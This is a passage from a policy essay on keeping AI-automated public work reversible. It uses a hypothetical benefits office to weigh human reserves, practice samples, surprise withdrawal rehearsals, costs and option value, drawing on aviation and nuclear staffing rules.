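The plan also has to name the person who decides whether to act on a trigger, a deputy, and what each can order. They might stop AI decisions for one type of household, restore an earlier version of the system, or return all the work to people. Robodebt and Birmingham went ahead despite warnings, so anyone who declines to act on a trigger should have to publish the reasons. It would also help if the decision-maker's pay did not depend on savings from automation.

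An office could defeat this plan by relabelling errors as differences of opinion. To check for this, a tester would look at how the office settles disagreements between caseworkers and the AI system. If senior staff side with the system nearly every time, outside caseworkers could decide 50 of the disputed claims afresh. The tester could also feed the figures from a known past failure into the alarm to see whether it goes off.

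### Keeping records and procedures that people can use

In an article on GovLoop, a website for public officials, the consultant Rhonda Farrell recommends that agencies keep a "version diary" of changes to their AI systems, plan how to export the records, and write exit terms into contracts. The benefits office would also need to keep claimants' letters and documents in a form people can read. Whenever the law changed, it would update the caseworkers' manual along with the AI system's instructions.

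Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations*, recommend that software and its human supervisors use the same representation of a task. For instance, the AI system could record a claimant's income on the same line-by-line worksheet that a caseworker would use. A caseworker could then take over a half-finished claim without converting it to another format.

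A complete archive may still be of little use. Asatiani and colleagues studied a telecoms firm that collected rulebooks and process designs from its automation projects in a central store. Much of the material did not meet the needs of local projects, and the central team and local units communicated too little to adapt it. The paper suggests employing people to help each unit use what others have learned.

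AI can now draft a polished manual overnight, so having one is little evidence that staff could do the work without AI. A tester could give the manual and 20 claim files to an experienced caseworker from another office, with the AI system switched off. If the caseworker cannot decide the claims, or applies the old version of a rule that changed last year, the manual is not ready.

### Keeping people in practice

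Airlines have long had to keep pilots competent at work that machines usually do. Officials at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimated in the mid-2010s that pilots used automation 90% of the time. But a pilot may have to take over within seconds.

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes two US examples. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. A reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every reactor operator takes an operating test each year.

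The FAA's nonbinding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions are suitable. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It also cautions that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's skill. Airlines should add surprises, such as an approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

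An older audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), shows how practice can be allowed for but rarely happen. One of the nine airlines the auditors visited limited hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, which sounded like the FAA's own advice, but its managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew in them. A pilot who graded others for the FAA said most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during the check. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot.

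Asking the pilots about their hand flying would have revealed little about their skill. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet the pilots' average scores for hand-flown manoeuvres were below the FAA's standard. The FAA has since added compulsory manual flying exercises, so these findings may not describe airline pilots today.

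The benefits office could keep its caseworkers in practice by having them decide 6,000 ordinary claims a year, 5% of all the claims it receives, without seeing the AI's answer. The office would pick these at random from the claims the AI system would otherwise decide. Caseworkers might cheat by pasting files into an AI model of their own, and managers might swap in easy claims to save time. To guard against this, software could make the random selection and a tester could watch some of the work.

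Testers should also measure skill directly. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in cases that are otherwise correct and counting false alarms as well as missed errors. They use a standard measure of how well someone can tell good cases from bad ones:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases wrongly flagged).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct cases scores about 1.64, almost the same as someone who catches 79% and wrongly flags 20%. An office could therefore catch many more errors without any gain in skill by telling its caseworkers to be more suspicious on test day, but this would be visible in the false alarms.

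*The Institutional Window* gives a reason to doubt that a 5% sample is enough. In its model, people learn from cases in which the AI fails and forget when they are not involved. To keep their skill, they must work on at least this share of cases:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

*γ* is how fast they forget, *φ* is how fast they learn and *π* is how often the AI fails. The share rises as the AI fails less often. The paper's estimates are at least 60% for software development and 85% for radiology.

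The model may be too pessimistic about the benefits office, because a caseworker who decides a claim from scratch can learn from it even if the AI system would have got it right. Skill probably also depends more on how each person spends the week than on the office's share of manual work. The office should therefore give the 6,000 claims to people who decide claims full time, rather than spread them among managers who would each decide a few dozen a year. Regular tests would show whether that is enough.

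### What three extra caseworkers would do

A caseworker decides 2,000 ordinary claims a year, so the office needs three caseworkers for the sample in addition to the 12 who stayed. At €60,000 each, they cost €180,000 a year. Cutting 48 posts saves a gross €2.88 million a year, and the sample uses about 6% of that.

The sample also measures the AI system's errors. If the true error rate is 3%, caseworkers will find about 180 errors a year, and the office can estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. If one claim in 200 comes from an unusual kind of household that the system mishandles, about 30 of those claims will be in the sample. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a second person would have to settle each disagreement between a caseworker and the system.

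If the office withdrew the AI system, 15 caseworkers could decide 2,500 claims a month. That would cover every urgent claim if no more than a quarter of the 10,000 monthly claims were urgent. If 30% were urgent, 500 people in urgent need would join the queue each month. The office would need a way to identify urgent claims without AI, such as a question on the form about whether the claimant has money for food and rent.

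The other 7,500 claims would still wait. Without the three extra caseworkers, the monthly backlog would be 8,000, so these caseworkers barely shorten the queue. They are more useful as trainers. In the year 5 example, 18 experienced caseworkers had to train 42 beginners, whereas with the reserve, 21 would train 39. The office could also make provisional payments to people in the queue and correct the amounts later. This would reduce hardship but lead to some overpayments.

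Fifteen people on the first day may not be enough if some leave under the strain. Gan and Gan point out that a promise to retrain is no substitute for a reserve, because new training cannot help with decisions that come before it takes effect. If an institution needs *K* people throughout, keeps a share *q* of them each month and gets its first new help after *L* months, it has to start with

*K* / *q*^(*L* − 1).

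If the benefits office needs 15 caseworkers, loses 5% a month and gets new ones after four months, it has to start with 18. It could start with fewer if former staff had agreed to return at short notice.

### Rehearsing a withdrawal and publishing the result

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends testing fallbacks under real operating pressure, when time is short and the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere. Once a year, without warning, a regulator could tell the benefits office to work for a week as if the AI system were unavailable. The 15 caseworkers would decide about 580 of the 2,300 claims that arrive in a week, starting with the urgent ones. The AI system could process the others in the background and release its decisions at the end of the week, so no claimant would wait long.

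The office would also phone the former caseworkers on its recall list and ask who could start within a month. It would then publish how many claims it decided, how many it got wrong, how long it took to find the urgent ones and how many former caseworkers were available. If it used the same measures every year, outsiders could notice any decline in the fallback before anyone needed it.

An office that knew the date of the test could borrow staff, pay for overtime or let caseworkers secretly consult the AI system. The tester should therefore choose the week without announcing it, compare the people at work with the list of reserve staff, and ask the supplier for its usage log. Surprise also makes the result more realistic. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study that found pilots' responses to emergencies rehearsed in predictable training might not carry over to real flights.

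Published results could also help insurers, who might otherwise charge a careful institution as much as a careless one. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that more AI liability insurance will not help buyers recognise where human competence has been preserved unless insurers inspect how people actually work.

### The full cost

The whole requirement costs more than the sample alone. The figures below assume that recording the work takes one person a year and that keeping the manual and records up to date takes a half-time position.

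| Step | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the work | €60,000 | |
| Parallel run for one month | €240,000 | |
| Manual and records | | €30,000 |
| Deciding 6,000 claims by hand | | €180,000 |
| Rehearsals and outside tests | | €40,000 |
| Total | €300,000 | €250,000 |

The requirement costs €1.55 million over five years, or about 11% of the gross saving of €14.4 million. If the supplier's fees reduce the saving to €2 million a year, that share rises to about 16%.

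An institution left to choose for itself is likely to spend too little on a fallback, because other people suffer much of the harm from a failure. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that uses software to help check for errors. When the organisation bore all the harm from missed errors, it kept enough human skill to catch 50% of them when the software first failed. That fell to 23% when it bore only 30% of the harm. The benefits office may bear an even smaller share, since claimants are the ones who go without money. This is a reason to require the spending even if the ministry objects that the money would do more good if it went to claimants.

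### Paying to keep a choice open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why a choice can have this value even for someone who does not mind risk. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or later, but can never restore it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has extra value because it can still use what it learns, which it could not do after flooding the valley.

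A redesign is similar if the office loses the ability to return to human work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI system will save €2 million a year and a 20% chance that it will do €2 million a year more harm than good. The office will know which after one year. With no way back, the redesign is worth €6 million on average over five years:

0.8 × €10 million − 0.2 × €10 million = €6 million.

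The office would go ahead. If the system turned out to be bad, a way back costing €1 million to use would let the office avoid €8 million in losses over the last four years. That is a 20% chance of saving a net €7 million, so the way back is worth €1.4 million. This is more than the €900,000 that three extra caseworkers cost over five years, but less than the €1.55 million for the whole requirement. The whole requirement would pay for itself only if the chance of a bad system were above 22%.

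An unprepared office could usually still return, but at a higher cost, so preparation is less valuable. In year 1, a return that took 12 months cost €2.46 million and one that took 3 months cost €1.02 million. If preparation accounted for that €1.44 million difference, it would be worth 20% of it, or €288,000, enough to pay for the three caseworkers for about 19 months.

Those figures use the low value of €20 for each undecided claim. At €100, the slow return would cost €10.1 million, more than the €8 million it would avoid, so an unprepared office would be locked in. A fast return would cost €2.9 million and still be worthwhile. Preparation would then be worth about €1 million, enough to keep the three caseworkers for more than five years.

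Option value also depends on learning how well the AI performs. An office that kept its caseworkers but never checked the AI's decisions would pay for the option of returning to human decisions without learning whether it should. As good results accumulate, the office has less left to learn and could keep fewer caseworkers in reserve, though a major new version of the model would make its performance uncertain again.

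### Competitive pressure

*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes organisations under intense pressure to keep up with competitors that use AI. A firm that maintains a fallback has higher costs than a rival that does not, and customers may see no difference for years. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that reduce their staff may maintain their output while losing the capacity to recover.

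A rule that covers every competitor removes most of this disadvantage. The cost may also be small compared with a firm's income. If an insurer spends 10% of its income on handling claims and AI cuts that spending by 60%, the insurer saves 6% of its income. Giving up 11% of that saving for a fallback would cost about 0.7% of its income.

Foreign firms not covered by the rule would still have an advantage, but the rule could cover everyone who sells in the domestic market, as many safety rules do. No domestic rule can bind a military's adversary, so armed forces would have to weigh the slower pace of human planning against the danger of depending on a system they might lose.

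### When people are the less safe choice

If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, requiring manual work could harm the people it is meant to protect. Adding a person to an AI system may not help. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a review of experiments that found people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was better than the person.

Suppose a new model gets 0.5% of claims wrong, while caseworkers still get 3% wrong. Deciding 6,000 claims by hand would produce 180 mistakes instead of 30. The office could prevent most of the extra harm by comparing each caseworker's decision with the AI's before telling the claimant the result. The two would disagree on about 210 claims, and reviewing those at 45 minutes each would take under 160 hours a year. In work such as flying or surgery, where nobody can safely compare two answers before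 acting, people can practise on simulators.

Better AI also weakens the fallback an institution needs when the AI fails. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, replacing the least informative checking software with the most informative raised the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organisation then stopped routine practice, and the share it caught when the software first failed fell from 75% to 21.5%. Average costs still fell, so the organisation's choice was reasonable. Santander's protocol, by contrast, assumes that resilience risk falls a little every year as AI becomes more reliable. That may be right about how often systems fail, but it leaves out how badly people cope with the failures.

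During a withdrawal, the office has to compare caseworkers who make some mistakes with a faulty AI system or with no decisions at all, because a working system is not available. If tests show that the caseworkers have become much less accurate, the fallback could aim for something narrower, such as getting provisional payments to everyone in urgent need.

### Work that no human team could resume

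Some AI systems do work that people never did, or never did on the same scale. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen 10 million payments a day for fraud. Checking them by hand at one minute each would take about 27,000 people. Keeping a few dozen staff practiced at this work would not let the bank go back to human screening.

Shelby calls such a dependency "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback, and recommends planning how to leave the supplier and using software that makes it easier to substitute another model. The bank could also keep simple fixed rules that let small payments through and hold large ones for staff to check. Gan and Gan likewise accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another good check, can safely delay decisions or suspend the service, or can get outside experts in time.

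For work of this kind, an institution could be required to have a safe way to stop or a simpler way to continue, and the tester would rehearse that instead. If it has neither, its board and regulator should have to approve the dependency openly before it begins.

### Which institutions to cover

The requirement would be excessive for a shop that uses AI to write product descriptions. Shelby sorts AI systems by how important the service is and how easily the firm could continue without the system. An important service with a possible fallback needs regular rehearsals, while an unimportant and easily replaced one needs only ordinary monitoring. One of Shelby's examples is a customer service assistant backed by a staffed contact centre. The firm can manage without the assistant today, but it will be tempted to cut the contact centre until it can no longer manage without the assistant.

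How easily people can go elsewhere should count too. Benefit claimants, emergency patients and defendants awaiting a bail decision usually cannot. A sensible rule would begin with institutions that make decisions people like these depend on and that have given most of the work to AI.

A reversibility requirement needs a definition of "most of the work" that institutions cannot easily get around. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning when AI does at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, and no regulation requires a person at any step. Suppose a process has five steps of 20 minutes each and AI does four of them, for a share of exactly 80%. If the company records the human step as taking 21 minutes, the share falls to 79% and the process no longer triggers the warning. A regulator would have to time the work independently, and should look more closely at institutions that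 report shares just below 80%.

Small institutions might not be able to afford their own reserve of caseworkers. Ten local offices that handle the same benefit could share one, provided they use different AI suppliers. If all ten rely on the same model, they could lose it on the same day and all need the shared caseworkers at once.

Institutions that have already redesigned their work can no longer record what their former staff did or run the old arrangement beside the new one. They could still start having staff decide a sample of cases by hand, while some experienced people remain to teach them. To do this, the benefits office would need to hire the three extra caseworkers before the other 12 retire.
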